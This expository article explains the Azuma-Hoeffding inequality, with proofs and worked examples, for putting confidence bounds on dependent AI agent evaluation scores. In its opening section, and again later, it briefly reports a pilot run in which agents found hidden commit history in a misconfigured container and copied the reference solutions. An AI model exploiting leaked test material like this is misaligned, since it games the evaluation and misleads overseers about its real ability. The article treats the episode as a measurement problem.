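# The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality and confidence bounds for dependent evaluation results

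## Dependent scores and the fixed conditional mean

The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality limits the probability that a sum of random quantities, which may depend on one another, ends up far from the sum of their expected values, each taken given the earlier quantities. Kazuoki Azuma and Wassily Hoeffding proved it independently in the 1960s, and computer scientists routinely use it to analyse randomized algorithms. It is also relevant to AI evaluation, where an evaluator reports a system's average score over many tasks and must say how far chance could have moved that average. The textbook method assumes that no attempt influences another, which is false in many current evaluations.

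Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, had agents work through up to 40 tasks in a single session, with conversation history and files carried over from task to task. In one sequence, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130 records, then reused it in later tasks without removing the limit. Runs with fixed-limit scripts succeeded 77.2% of the time, against 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had retrieved everything. The comparison is observational, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. In a pilot run that the team discarded, carryover instead raised the success rate. A misconfigured container let agents find the hidden commit history during early tasks and copy the reference solutions from it, and by the third task they succeeded every time.

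The tester can also make scores dependent. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a test that re-estimates an agent's ability after every answer and then asks whichever remaining question is most informative at that estimate. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper benchmarking methods, calls this adaptive evaluation, a term it also applies to methods that use the results so far to decide when to stop. Even if the system under test has no memory, its second score depends on its first, because the first answer determined the second question.

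Researchers who attach error bounds to agent evaluations mostly use independent trials. *Prefix Executability* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality, the version for independent quantities, under an explicit assumption that the sampled episodes are independent and identically distributed. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) does the same and warns that successive results along one path are dependent and cannot be treated as independent samples. Froger and colleagues instead compute confidence intervals by resampling whole sequences rather than single tasks. This accounts for the dependence within a session but reduces 420 coding tasks to 11 units. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality keeps the single trial as the unit and replaces independence with a condition on means.

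### Scores, histories and martingale differences

The score X_t is the numerical result of trial t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A binary score is 0 or 1, and a graded score can also take values in between. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds. It scores code-generation tasks as completed or not, and tool-use tasks by the share of subtasks the agent finished.

The history F_{t−1} is everything known before trial t begins, including earlier scores and any choices based on them. For the agent with the contacts script, it includes the script. The histories form a filtration, F_0 ⊆ F_1 ⊆ F_2 ⊆ …, which means that each one contains all the earlier ones. A quantity is predictable if F_{t−1} determines its value for trial t.

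The conditional mean is the expected score of a trial given its history:

m_t = E[X_t | F_{t−1}].

One can picture the conditional mean as the average result of rerunning trial t very many times from exactly the same starting point. Yang and colleagues write this mean as P_q(H), an agent's expected performance on task q after an ordered history H of other tasks. They call performance "path-dependent" if changing the earlier tasks, or only their order, can change P_q(H). In their preliminary study, reordering the same tasks changed the agents' ranking.

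Subtracting the conditional mean from the score leaves the part that nobody could have predicted from the history. This is the martingale difference:

D_t = X_t − E[X_t | F_{t−1}].

Suppose an agent, given the history so far, has a 0.8 chance of passing the next task. Then D_t is 0.2 if it passes and −0.8 if it fails, so its expected value is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The same holds for any score because the history determines m_t, so E[D_t | F_{t−1}] = m_t − m_t = 0.

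The running total M_t = D_1 + … + D_t is a martingale, which means that E[M_t | F_{t−1}] = M_{t−1}. As Aspnes (2020), in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms*, puts it informally, the best guess for the next value is wherever the total stands now. Adding up X_t = m_t + D_t over n trials and dividing by n gives

average score = average conditional mean + M_n/n.

The inequality bounds the last term with high probability, so what we can infer about the system from the average score depends on the average conditional mean. The simplest assumption, called the fixed conditional mean, is that m_t equals the same number p on every trial, whatever the history.

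### Three conditions

Independence is a much stronger demand. It requires that the history change nothing at all about the next score, neither its mean nor its spread nor the chance of any particular value. An evaluator gets independent scores by drawing every task at random from the same pool, putting it back afterwards, and wiping the agent's session each time. The scores then also share a common mean. (Independence alone does not guarantee a common mean. A fixed list of easy and hard tasks, each run in a fresh session, gives independent scores with unequal means.)

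When the conditional mean is fixed, the history can change the distribution of the next score but not its mean. Econometricians call this mean independence. Under the standard definition, given in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence* (2026), U is mean independent of D if E[U | D] = E[U].

The weakest of the three conditions fixes only the overall mean of each trial, E[X_t] = p, averaged over all possible histories before it. Valiant and Wootters (2026), in *Martingales, the Doob Martingale, and Azuma-Hoeffding Tail Bounds*, give an example showing that this doesn't guarantee that the average score approaches p as trials are added. With probability 1/2 every score is 0, and with probability 1/2 every score is 1. Each trial has overall mean 0.5, but the average over n trials is either 0 or 1, however large n is. The conditional mean is 0.5 before the first trial and either 0 or 1 after it.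 A broken grader that passes everything or fails everything would produce scores like these.

Independent scores with a common mean p have conditional mean p given any history. If scores have conditional mean p given any history, averaging over histories shows that their overall mean is also p. The converses fail, since scores with a fixed conditional mean can still be dependent, and scores with a common overall mean can have conditional means that vary with the history.

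Correlations between earlier and later scores can fail to reveal that the conditional mean is not fixed. *Testing the martingale difference hypothesis using martingale difference divergence function* (2023) points out that a series can have zero autocorrelation while its conditional mean depends nonlinearly on the past. For example, let the first two of three binary scores be independent fair coin flips, and let the third be 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any two of the scores are independent of each other, so every correlation is zero, but the first two together determine the third.

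### A dependent sequence with a fixed conditional mean

An agent's graded scores might follow this rule. After a score of 1, the next score is always 0.5. On the first trial, and after any other score, the next score is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This could happen if a complete success leaves behind a script that reliably handles half of the next task, and the agent otherwise tries a new approach that either completes the whole task or none of it.

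The conditional mean is 0.5 in both cases, as 0.5 for certain has mean 0.5 and so does a fair choice between 0 and 1. Over three trials, five sequences can occur:

| Scores on trials 1, 2 and 3 | Probability | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0.5, 1 | 1/4 | 0.83 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/8 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/8 | 0 |

The scores are dependent. A score of 1 occurs on the first trial half the time and on the second trial a quarter of the time, so if the scores were independent, one run in eight would begin 1, 1, but no run does. The conditional mean of the next score is fixed, but its conditional variance is 0 after a 1 and 1/4 otherwise.

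Although the first score does not help predict the mean of the second, the second can reveal the first. A second score of 0.5 occurs only after a first score of 1, so the expected first score given that observation is 1, not 0.5. This does not violate the condition, which concerns only predictions of the next trial from the history before it.

### Binary scores with a fixed conditional mean are independent

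No such example exists for pass/fail results. The mean of a binary score is simply the probability that it equals 1, so a fixed conditional mean p says that every trial has success probability p given any history. Take a particular string of results x_1, …, x_n with k ones in it. The chain rule of probability gives

P(X_1 = x_1, …, X_n = x_n) = P(X_1 = x_1) × P(X_2 = x_2 | X_1 = x_1) × … × P(X_n = x_n | X_1 = x_1, …, X_{n−1} = x_{n−1}).

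Each factor is p where the string has a 1 and 1 − p where it has a 0. The product is therefore

p^k (1 − p)^(n−k),

which is exactly the probability of that string under n independent flips of a coin with bias p. With p = 0.7, for instance, the string 1, 0, 1 has probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147, and so does any other order of two passes and one failure. The history may contain more than the scores, such as files or the tester's notes, but this changes nothing, because a probability that equals p for every version of the extra information still equals p after averaging over it.

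The argument works because the mean of a binary score determines its whole distribution. Once the conditional mean is fixed at p, the variance must be p(1 − p), and the past cannot affect the distribution. With three possible values, different distributions can have the same mean, so the past can still affect the distribution, as it does in the graded sequence above.

An evaluator who reports pass rates and assumes the same success probability on every trial, whatever came before, has assumed independence, even if they concede that the tasks in a session affect one another. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats each attempt at a given task as a coin flip with that task's own success probability and defines its reliability metrics for independent attempts. Relaxing independence to a fixed conditional mean would not have made these metrics apply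 more widely to repeated attempts at one task, scored pass or fail.

This result has a consequence for adaptive tests. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the simplest model behind them, in which a system of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), where the constant a measures how sharply items separate strong systems from weak ones. The probability is 0.5 when difficulty matches ability, and in this model such items are also the most informative. If a tester already knew the ability exactly and never ran out of matching items, every score would have conditional mean 0.5, so the scores would be independent fair coin flips whether the system was weak or strong. All the information about ability would then be in the difficulty of the items, and none in the average score. Real testers only estimate ability as they go, so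 the conditional mean varies around 0.5 depending on earlier answers, and the scores are dependent.

### Where the martingale condition asks for less than independence

Weighted scores behave similarly to the graded scores in the sequence above. Aspnes describes a gambler who stakes between 0 and 1 on each round of a fair game and can choose each stake based on earlier rounds, or stop betting after heavy losses. Her gains are dependent (once she stops, all later gains are 0), but each has expected value zero given the past. Valiant and Wootters give a version in which the house limits the stake, and stress that the resulting bound holds for every betting strategy.

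The counterpart in testing is a weight w_t between 0 and 1 that the tester sets from the history. If the score X_t has fixed conditional mean p, then w_t(X_t − p) has conditional mean w_t(p − p) = 0, even if the tester doubles the weight after every failure. The weight must be predictable, meaning that it is set before the result is known. If the tester waits for the result and then gives passes weight 1 and failures weight 0, the conditional mean is p(1 − p), and running more trials does not remove this bias.

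Binary scores can be dependent when the conditional mean is allowed to vary. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, considers a trial in which the design chooses each patient's treatment from the outcomes so far. The success probability p_t = P(X_t = 1 | F_{t−1}) then varies with the history, and the outcomes are in general dependent. The differences X_t − p_t still have conditional mean zero, so the observed number of successes stays close to the sum of the p_t. The same applies to the agents that found the hidden commit history, whose success probability climbed to about 1 within three tasks. Their average score would be close to the average conditional mean of that run, but it would not estimate how the same agents do in fresh sessions, where the exploit never appeared.

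Sometimes an evaluator has only a limit to offer. Let a score of 1 now record a failure, say a forbidden action, and suppose the claim under test is that the chance of failure never exceeds p = 0.02, whatever has happened earlier in the session. Nobody needs to know the actual chance on any trial, and it can vary freely below the limit. Splitting the excess over the limit gives

X_t − p = (m_t − p) + D_t,

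where m_t − p is predictable and never positive. The running total of X_t − p is a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value, given the history, is at most its present value. Aspnes's example is a gambler's winnings in a real casino, where the odds favour the house. Summing over trials shows that the number of failures exceeds pn by no more than M_n, so any limit on how large M_n can get is also a limit on the excess failures. The protection is one-sided. An agent that never fails satisfies the claim as well, so the assumption cannot rule out a count far below pn.

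### Why the errors cancel

Averages settle down because positive and negative errors offset each other, and for independent scores that follows from their being uncorrelated. Martingale differences are uncorrelated too. Take two trials s < t. By the time trial t begins, D_s is part of the history, so it acts as a known number when one takes the expectation given F_{t−1}:

E[D_s D_t] = E[D_s × E(D_t | F_{t−1})] = E[D_s × 0] = 0.

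Expanding the square of M_n = D_1 + … + D_n produces the n squared terms and all the cross terms, and every cross term has expectation zero. Hence

E[M_n²] = E[D_1²] + … + E[D_n²].

Because scores lie between 0 and 1, X_t² is at most X_t. The conditional variance of X_t is therefore at most m_t − m_t² = m_t(1 − m_t), which never exceeds 1/4. It follows that the variance of M_n/n is at most 1/(4n) and its standard deviation is at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.025 for 400 trials. By contrast, in the all-or-nothing example of Valiant and Wootters, every pair of scores has covariance 1/4, and the standard deviation of the average is 0.5 for every n.

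The graded sequence varies less than the general limit allows. If a_t is the chance that score t equals 1, the rule gives a_{t+1} = (1 − a_t)/2, which converges to 1/3. About a third of the trials therefore follow a score of 1 and add no variance, while the other two thirds add 1/4 each, for an average of 1/6 per trial. Over 600 trials, the standard deviation of the average score is about 0.017, compared with 0.020 for fair coin flips.

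Chebyshev's inequality uses the variance to show that the average score misses the average conditional mean by ε or more with probability at most 1/(4nε²). For 400 trials and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1/16, which is rather weak. Zero correlation alone can't give a much better one, as an enlarged version of the three-score example shows. Suppose ten fair coins are flipped, and each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets of the coins gets a score of 1 if it contains an odd number of heads and 0 otherwise. Each score has mean 0.5, and any two are independent. But all 1,023 scores are 0 if every coin lands tails, which has probability 1/1,024. Chebyshev's bound on the probability of a miss of 0.5 or more is 1/1,023, almost exactly the true value. If the scores had a fixed conditional mean of 0.5, they would all be 0 with probability 2^(−1023). Their conditional mean is not fixed, because the earlier scores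 eventually reveal all ten coins and so determine the rest. Azuma and Hoeffding used the condition on the mean at every step, not just the absence of correlation, and so obtained a bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of trials.

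## The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality and its proof

Suppose that before each trial the history fixes an interval [A_t, B_t] that is certain to contain the martingale difference D_t. The interval may move from trial to trial, but its length B_t − A_t never exceeds a constant c_t, set before the test begins. Then, for every a > 0,

P(D_1 + … + D_n ≥ a) ≤ exp(−2a² / (c_1² + … + c_n²)).

Roch states the result this way in *Azuma's inequality*. This is the range form of the inequality, since the bound depends on each difference only through the length of its range.

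A score lies between 0 and 1, so D_t = X_t − m_t lies between −m_t and 1 − m_t. The history determines both ends of this interval, and its length is always 1, so the inequality applies with c_t = 1. Setting a = nε shows that the average score exceeds the average conditional mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). For 400 trials and ε = 0.1, this is exp(−8), or about 0.0003. The differences −D_t satisfy the same conditions, so the same bound holds for an average score that is too low. The two averages therefore differ by 0.1 or more with probability at most 0.0007, compared with the bound of 1/16 from Chebyshev's inequality.

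The ends of the interval must be predictable. Otherwise one could choose the interval from D_t to D_t, which has length 0, and conclude that the total never moves. The ends must also be allowed to depend on earlier trials. Raginsky and Sason (2012), in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding*, quote a version in which the ends are constants. If an agent's conditional mean can range from 0.2 to 0.9, depending on what happened earlier in the session, the only constant interval sure to contain every difference is [−0.9, 0.8], with length 1.7. The bound for 400 trials and ε = 0.1 then rises from 0.0003 to 0.06.

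### The symmetric form and its cost

Many texts assume instead that |D_t| ≤ c_t and conclude that

P(D_1 + … + D_n ≥ a) ≤ exp(−a² / (2(c_1² + … + c_n²))).

This symmetric form follows from the range form. If |D_t| ≤ c_t, then D_t lies in [−c_t, c_t], which has length 2c_t. Replacing c_t with 2c_t in the range form gives the formula above.

When a score's conditional mean is unknown, the best bound on the size of the difference is |D_t| ≤ 1. The symmetric form then allows differences anywhere in [−1, 1], but the possible differences on any single trial fit in an interval of length 1. If the conditional mean is 0.8, for example, the difference lies between −0.8 and 0.2. The symmetric form therefore uses an interval twice as long as necessary, which makes the exponent a quarter of what it could be. Rio (2013), in *Extensions of the Hoeffding-Azuma inequalities*, gives the constant in the exponent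 as 2 for values in [0, 1] and 1/2 for values in [−1, 1].

| Method, for 400 scores | Probability of a miss of 0.1 or more in either direction |
| --- | --- |
| Symmetric form with c_t = 1 | at most 0.27 |
| Chebyshev's inequality | at most 0.0625 |
| Range form with c_t = 1 | at most 0.0007 |
| Fair coin flips, actual value | about 0.00008 |

In this example the symmetric form does worse than Chebyshev's inequality, which makes no use of exponentials at all. To bring its bound down to that of the range form, one has to double a. At any given error probability the half-width of the confidence interval therefore doubles, and the evaluator gets nothing in return, because the assumptions about the scores are the same. (The two forms agree if the conditional mean is known to be exactly 0.5 on every trial, since then |D_t| ≤ 0.5.)

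The constant 2 in the range form can't be raised for scores in general. Raginsky and Sason compare the inequality with the central limit theorem for fair coin flips and find that the exponent is exact. The remaining gap in the table comes from factors that shrink much more slowly than the exponential. Rio also uses a sharper exponent, due to Krafft (1969), which replaces 2ε² with 2ε² + 4ε⁴/9. For 400 trials and ε = 0.1, this raises the exponent from 8 to 8.02. A larger improvement requires knowing more about the scores, such as that their variance is small.

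### The proof

Let M_n = D_1 + … + D_n, as before, and let V = c_1² + … + c_n². The proof begins with Markov's inequality: if Y is never negative, then P(Y ≥ b) ≤ E[Y]/b for any b > 0. This holds because Y is at least b when the event Y ≥ b occurs and at least 0 otherwise, so its mean is at least b × P(Y ≥ b).

Chebyshev's inequality comes from applying this to the square of M_n. Here one applies it to an exponential. For any λ > 0, M_n ≥ a holds exactly when e^(λM_n) ≥ e^(λa), so

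P(M_n ≥ a) ≤ e^(−λa) E[e^(λM_n)].

This device is usually named after Herman Chernoff, who published it in 1952, though Raginsky and Sason trace it to Sergei Bernstein's 1927 textbook. The exponential turns a sum into a product, e^(λD_1) × … × e^(λD_n), which we can handle one factor at a time. To do this, we need a bound on the mean of a single factor.

**Hoeffding's lemma.** If D has mean 0 and lies in [A, B], then for every λ

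E[e^(λD)] ≤ exp(λ²(B − A)²/8).

If A = B, then D is always 0 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the function e^(λx) is convex, so between A and B its graph lies below the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

e^(λx) ≤ [(B − x)/(B − A)] e^(λA) + [(x − A)/(B − A)] e^(λB).

Put D in place of x and take the mean. The right-hand side is linear in D and E[D] = 0, so D simply drops out. With p = −A/(B − A) and u = λ(B − A), what is left is

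E[e^(λD)] ≤ (1 − p)e^(−pu) + p e^((1−p)u) = e^(φ(u)),

where φ(u) = −pu + ln(1 − p + pe^u).

It remains to show that φ(u) ≤ u²/8. Both φ and its first derivative are 0 at u = 0. Its second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = pe^u/(1 − p + pe^u) lies between 0 and 1, so the second derivative is at most 1/4. Taylor's theorem with a second-order remainder then gives φ(u) ≤ (1/2)(1/4)u² = u²/8. Since u² = λ²(B − A)², this bound equals λ²(B − A)²/8, which proves the lemma.

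For a score, A = −m and B = 1 − m, so p is the conditional mean m. The straight line meets the exponential only at the ends of the interval, which are the only values a binary score takes. Binary scores therefore have the largest exponential moment among all scores with a given mean, and the lemma's bound is looser when the score can also take values between 0 and 1. The bound is also looser when the mean is close to 0 or 1, because q(1 − q) reaches its maximum of 1/4 only at q = 1/2.

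Course notes from Carnegie Mellon University give a proof of the lemma that better explains the 1/4. The second derivative of ln E[e^(λD)] with respect to λ is the variance D would have if its probabilities were reweighted in proportion to e^(λD). Reweighting keeps D within [A, B], and a variable confined to an interval of length L has variance at most L²/4. Taylor's theorem multiplies this bound by 1/2, which gives the 8 in the lemma.

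**Removing the last difference.** Now return to the martingale. Once the history F_{n−1} is given, A_n and B_n are fixed numbers and D_n has mean 0. The lemma therefore applies to the conditional distribution of D_n:

E[e^(λD_n) | F_{n−1}] ≤ exp(λ²c_n²/8).

The earlier total M_{n−1} is also part of the history. Taking the mean in two stages, first given F_{n−1} and then over all histories, gives

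E[e^(λM_n)] = E[e^(λM_{n−1}) × E(e^(λD_n) | F_{n−1})] ≤ exp(λ²c_n²/8) × E[e^(λM_{n−1})].

One difference is gone, and a constant has taken its place. Repeating the step for trial n − 1, then n − 2 and so on down to the first trial leaves

E[e^(λM_n)] ≤ exp(λ²V/8).

**Choosing λ.** Markov's inequality then gives P(M_n ≥ a) ≤ exp(−λa + λ²V/8) for every λ > 0. The exponent is quadratic in λ and has its minimum, −2a²/V, at λ = 4a/V. This proves that P(M_n ≥ a) ≤ exp(−2a²/V).

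With 400 scores and a = 40, the best choice is λ = 0.4. Each trial contributes a factor of at most e^0.02, or 1.0202, so the product of all 400 factors is at most e^8, roughly 3,000. Markov's inequality divides this by e^16, which is nearly nine million, to give a bound of e^(−8). For a fair coin flip the actual factor is 1.0201, so Hoeffding's lemma loosens the bound very little in that case.

### The line that uses independence

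Hoeffding's proof for independent quantities has the same steps, except that it deals with all the factors at once:

E[e^(λD_1) × … × e^(λD_n)] = E[e^(λD_1)] × … × E[e^(λD_n)].

Only this line needs independence, which guarantees that the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Aspnes likewise presents the martingale proof as Hoeffding's argument with the martingale property replacing independence here.

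The martingale proof doesn't recover the equality between the mean of the product and the product of the means. In the graded sequence from the previous section, where 0.5 always follows a 1, the mean of the product for the first two trials and λ = 2 is 1.64, whereas the product of the means is 1.96. Reversing the rule, so that 0.5 always follows a 0 and a fair choice between 0 and 1 follows a 1, leaves the product of the means at 1.96 but raises the mean of the product to 2.28. Dependence can therefore raise the exponential moment above its value for independent scores with the same individual distributions. Both means of the product, 1.64 and 2.28, are below the lemma's bound of e, or about 2.72.

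The conditional mean of e^(λD_n) may depend on the past, and so may be correlated with e^(λM_{n−1}), but its upper bound exp(λ²c_n²/8) is the same for every history, so we can take the bound outside the expectation. If D_n had a nonzero conditional mean, the term in D that dropped out of the lemma would remain, and this step would fail.

The argument does not use the rest of the distribution. *Hoeffding's inequality in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) makes this explicit by recasting the proof as a game. Before each round, a forecaster announces only an interval and an expected value, and a sceptic bets against the expected value. The sceptic has a betting strategy that would make a large gain if the average strayed far from the forecasts, and the inequality follows without anyone specifying a full probability distribution.

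Vovk also notes that the individual lengths don't have to be known in advance, as long as the sum of their squares is. This helps a tester who sets the weight w_t of each trial from the history, so that w_t(X_t − m_t) lies in an interval of length w_t. A tester who commits only to weights between 0 and 1 has to use c_t = 1, which for 400 trials and a = 20 gives a bound of exp(−2), or 0.14. A tester who also commits beforehand to keeping the sum of the squared weights at or below 100 gets exp(−8) for the same a, and can still choose the individual weights during the test. The proof replaces e^(λM_t) with exp(λM_t − λ²(w_1² + … + w_t²)/8), which by Hoeffding's lemma is a supermartingale that starts at 1, so its mean never exceeds 1.

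### When only a limit on the mean is available

If the chance of a forbidden action never exceeds p, the number of failures exceeds pn by at most M_n, as the previous section showed. With each failure scored as 1, it follows that

P(X_1 + … + X_n − pn ≥ a) ≤ exp(−2a²/n).

The proof above also works for the differences X_t − p. Since X_t − p = (m_t − p) + D_t, their conditional exponential moment is e^(λ(m_t − p)) times that of D_t, and this extra factor is at most 1 because λ > 0 and m_t ≤ p. The lower tail requires a negative λ, which makes the extra factor at least 1, so the argument fails. For a claim such as "the success probability is always at least 0.9", the argument works with negative λ instead, and the inequality bounds the probability that the number of successes falls a given amount below 0.9n.

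The general statement is for supermartingales. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (Frey, Manton and Zhu, 2026) proves the range form by splitting the process into a martingale and a predictable part that never increases, just as X_t − p splits here. That paper's printed bound is missing the minus sign in its exponent. *On the tradeoff between almost sure error tolerance and mean deviation frequency* (2023) gives the corresponding symmetric form.

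With p = 0.02 and 400 trials, the claim allows for 8 failures on average. If it is true, 48 or more failures have probability at most 0.0003, so such a count would be strong evidence against it. For 28 or more failures, the bound is only 0.14. This is very loose, because if failures were independent and each had probability exactly 0.02, the chance of 28 or more would be below one in a million. The range form gives the same bound for a given deviation whether the failure probability is 0.02 or 0.5, even though the scores vary far less at 0.02. Variance-based bounds close much of this gap.

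### The papers of Hoeffding and Azuma

Textbooks divide the credit for the inequality differently. In *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963), Hoeffding mainly bounded sums of independent random variables. From these results he derived similar inequalities for some sums of dependent variables, including the sum of a random sample drawn without replacement from a finite population. An evaluator who randomly draws 400 different tasks from a fixed bank of 2,000 has such a sample.

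Hoeffding noted before Azuma that his inequalities remain valid for martingale differences, although Raginsky and Sason credit the extension to Azuma. Devroye (1991) reports Hoeffding's remark in *Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation*, and Vovk locates it at the end of the second section of the 1963 paper. Little of the proof has to change for the extension.

*Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables* (Azuma, 1967) studies how fast weighted sums of dependent random variables can grow in the long run. One of its theorems implies that, for any fixed c > 1, the sum of the first n martingale differences, each between −1 and 1, eventually stays within c√(2n ln ln n) of zero. The tail bound now named after Azuma appears only inside the proofs, and none of the paper's four references is to Hoeffding.

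He worked with two conditions. The first, which he labelled G, requires martingale differences whose conditional exponential moments satisfy

E[e^(λD_t) | F_{t−1}] ≤ exp(λ²c_t²/2) for every λ.

This is the conclusion of Hoeffding's lemma for the interval [−c_t, c_t], taken as an assumption. Azuma showed that differences with |D_t| ≤ c_t satisfy it. Take c_t = 1. The straight line that joins the endpoints of e^(λx) over [−1, 1] is

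cosh(λ) + x sinh(λ),

where cosh(λ) = (e^λ + e^(−λ))/2 and sinh(λ) = (e^λ − e^(−λ))/2. When one takes the conditional mean, the term in x vanishes and cosh(λ) remains. Comparing power series term by term shows that cosh(λ) ≤ e^(λ²/2), since (2k)! is at least 2^k k!. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare still prove the inequality this way. The argument is shorter than the proof of Hoeffding's lemma because the interval is centred on zero, which is also why it leads to the symmetric form.

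Azuma's other condition, labelled M, does not refer to the history. It requires bounded quantities for which the expected product of any distinct terms is zero: E[D_s] = 0, E[D_s D_t] = 0, E[D_r D_s D_t] = 0 and so on. Martingale differences satisfy this, by the same argument that showed them to be uncorrelated, but not every sequence that satisfies M is a martingale difference sequence. For example, let a first score be 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and let the second be 0 after a 0.5 and 0.75 otherwise. Both have mean 0.5, and the expected product of their deviations from 0.5 is zero, but the deviations are not martingale differences because the first score determines the second.

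This weaker condition is enough to prove the symmetric form without conditional expectations. If each D_t is between −1 and 1, then e^(λD_t) is at most cosh(λ) + D_t sinh(λ). When we multiply these n upper bounds and expand, every term except cosh(λ)^n contains a product of distinct D's and has expected value zero. So E[e^(λM_n)] is at most cosh(λ)^n, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

The requirement is still much stronger than zero correlation. In the earlier example of three uncorrelated scores, where the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ, the product of all three deviations from 0.5 is always −1/8. Condition M excludes this example and its enlarged version with 1,023 scores.

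The condition on products is of limited use for evaluation. If binary scores share a mean p and the deviations X_t − p satisfy the condition, the scores must be independent, because the expected values of all these products determine the joint distribution. Graded scores can satisfy it without being independent, but it imposes a separate requirement for every subset of the trials, and it is hard to see how an evaluator would justify them all without first arguing that the conditional mean is fixed.

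### McDiarmid's inequality

Suppose an agent searches a code base for security flaws in n independent sessions, reports at most one flaw in each, and the evaluator counts the different flaws it found. Whether a report adds to the count depends on the other sessions, so the count isn't a sum of independent scores. McDiarmid's inequality, from 1989, covers cases like this.

Let Z_1, …, Z_n be independent inputs, and let f be a function whose value changes by at most c_i when one replaces the i-th input and keeps the others. Then

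P(f(Z_1, …, Z_n) − E[f(Z_1, …, Z_n)] ≥ a) ≤ exp(−2a² / (c_1² + … + c_n²)).

In the flaw-hunting example every c_i is 1, because changing what one session reported can add or remove at most one distinct flaw. With 400 sessions, the chance of finding at least 40 more flaws than expected is at most exp(−8), and one doesn't need to know the expected number to say so. (Roch gives an equivalent example, in which someone throws balls into bins and counts the empty ones.)

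We prove this by revealing the inputs one at a time. Let V_i be the expected value of f given the first i inputs, so that V_0 is the overall expected value and V_n is f itself. Each difference V_i − V_{i−1} has mean zero given the first i−1 inputs, because V_{i−1} already averages over the possible values of the i-th input. These are therefore martingale differences, and they add up to f minus its expected value. The sequence V_0, …, V_n is called a Doob martingale.

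The range form then requires each revision to lie in an interval of length c_i. We fix the earlier inputs and compare two possible values of input i. For each value, the new estimate averages f over the later inputs. If the inputs are independent, the later ones have the same distribution in both cases, so the two averages differ by at most c_i. V_i therefore lies in an interval of length at most c_i, and the earlier inputs determine its ends.

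Using only |V_i − V_{i−1}| ≤ c_i would again reduce the exponent to a quarter of its value. Roch first derives this weaker bound, then cites the sharper one. In 1988, Devroye published a bound on the error of a method for estimating probability densities, and McDiarmid's inequality later improved its exponent by a factor of 16.

According to Raginsky and Sason, Shamir and Spencer brought this use of martingales into computer science. They studied the chromatic number of random graphs, which is the smallest number of colours needed to give every pair of connected points different colours. Changing the connections of one point changes this number by at most 1, so they could show that it stays close to its expected value without knowing that value.

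McDiarmid's inequality requires independent inputs. If changing input i also changes the distribution of the later ones, f can move by much more than c_i. Let f be the average of the all-or-nothing scores from the previous section, which are all 0 or all 1 with equal probability. Replacing a single score changes the average by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's formula would bound the chance that the average exceeds its expected value by 0.5 at exp(−n/2), but the actual chance is 1/2. Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, states McDiarmid's bound for arbitrarily dependent sequences, but the all-or-nothing scores are a counterexample.

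The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality holds for these scores. Only D_1 is nonzero, so over many trials the average score is very close to the average conditional mean. However, both are about 0.5 away from the overall expected value.

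## From the inequality to a confidence statement

The inequality takes a deviation and gives a limit on its probability. An evaluator usually wants the reverse: they pick an error probability δ and ask how far the average score could be from the quantity it estimates. Write X̄ for the average of n scores and m̄ for their average conditional mean, (m_1 + … + m_n)/n. The range form, applied to both tails, gives

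P(|X̄ − m̄| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the half-width

h = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval from X̄ − h to X̄ + h contains m̄. Solving for n instead gives the number of trials needed for a half-width of ε:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, so the half-width is 0.096 for 200 trials and 0.043 for 1,000. An agent that averages 0.72 over 1,000 trials gets an interval from 0.677 to 0.763. Halving the half-width takes four times as many trials. A half-width of 0.05 needs 738 trials, and one of 0.01 needs 18,445. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9%, which cuts δ from 0.05 to 0.001, widens the interval for 1,000 trials by only 44%, to 0.062 on either side.

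If only one direction matters, the evaluator can assign all of δ to one tail, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). For 1,000 trials, the distance from the average to the limit falls from 0.043 to 0.039. The evaluator must choose the direction before seeing the scores, since choosing it afterwards can double the error probability. They must also fix n in advance, because checking after every trial and stopping when the results look convenient requires wider intervals.

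The symmetric form with c_t = 1 doubles the half-width for 1,000 trials to 0.086, which the range form achieves with only 250.

### What the interval is about

If the conditional mean is fixed at p, then m̄ equals p, and the interval is a confidence interval for p. The expected score of the next trial is also p, provided the assumption still holds for that trial.

If the conditional mean varies, the interval estimates m̄, the average conditional mean of the trials actually run. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, study the same target and assume nothing about how it changes over time. The target can differ between runs of the same test. Suppose an agent that finds a shortcut in the first task succeeds 90% of the time afterwards, and otherwise succeeds 50%. Then m̄ is near 0.9 in some runs and near 0.5 in others. The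 guarantee is that at most 5% of all runs, counting both kinds together, produce an interval that misses that run's m̄.

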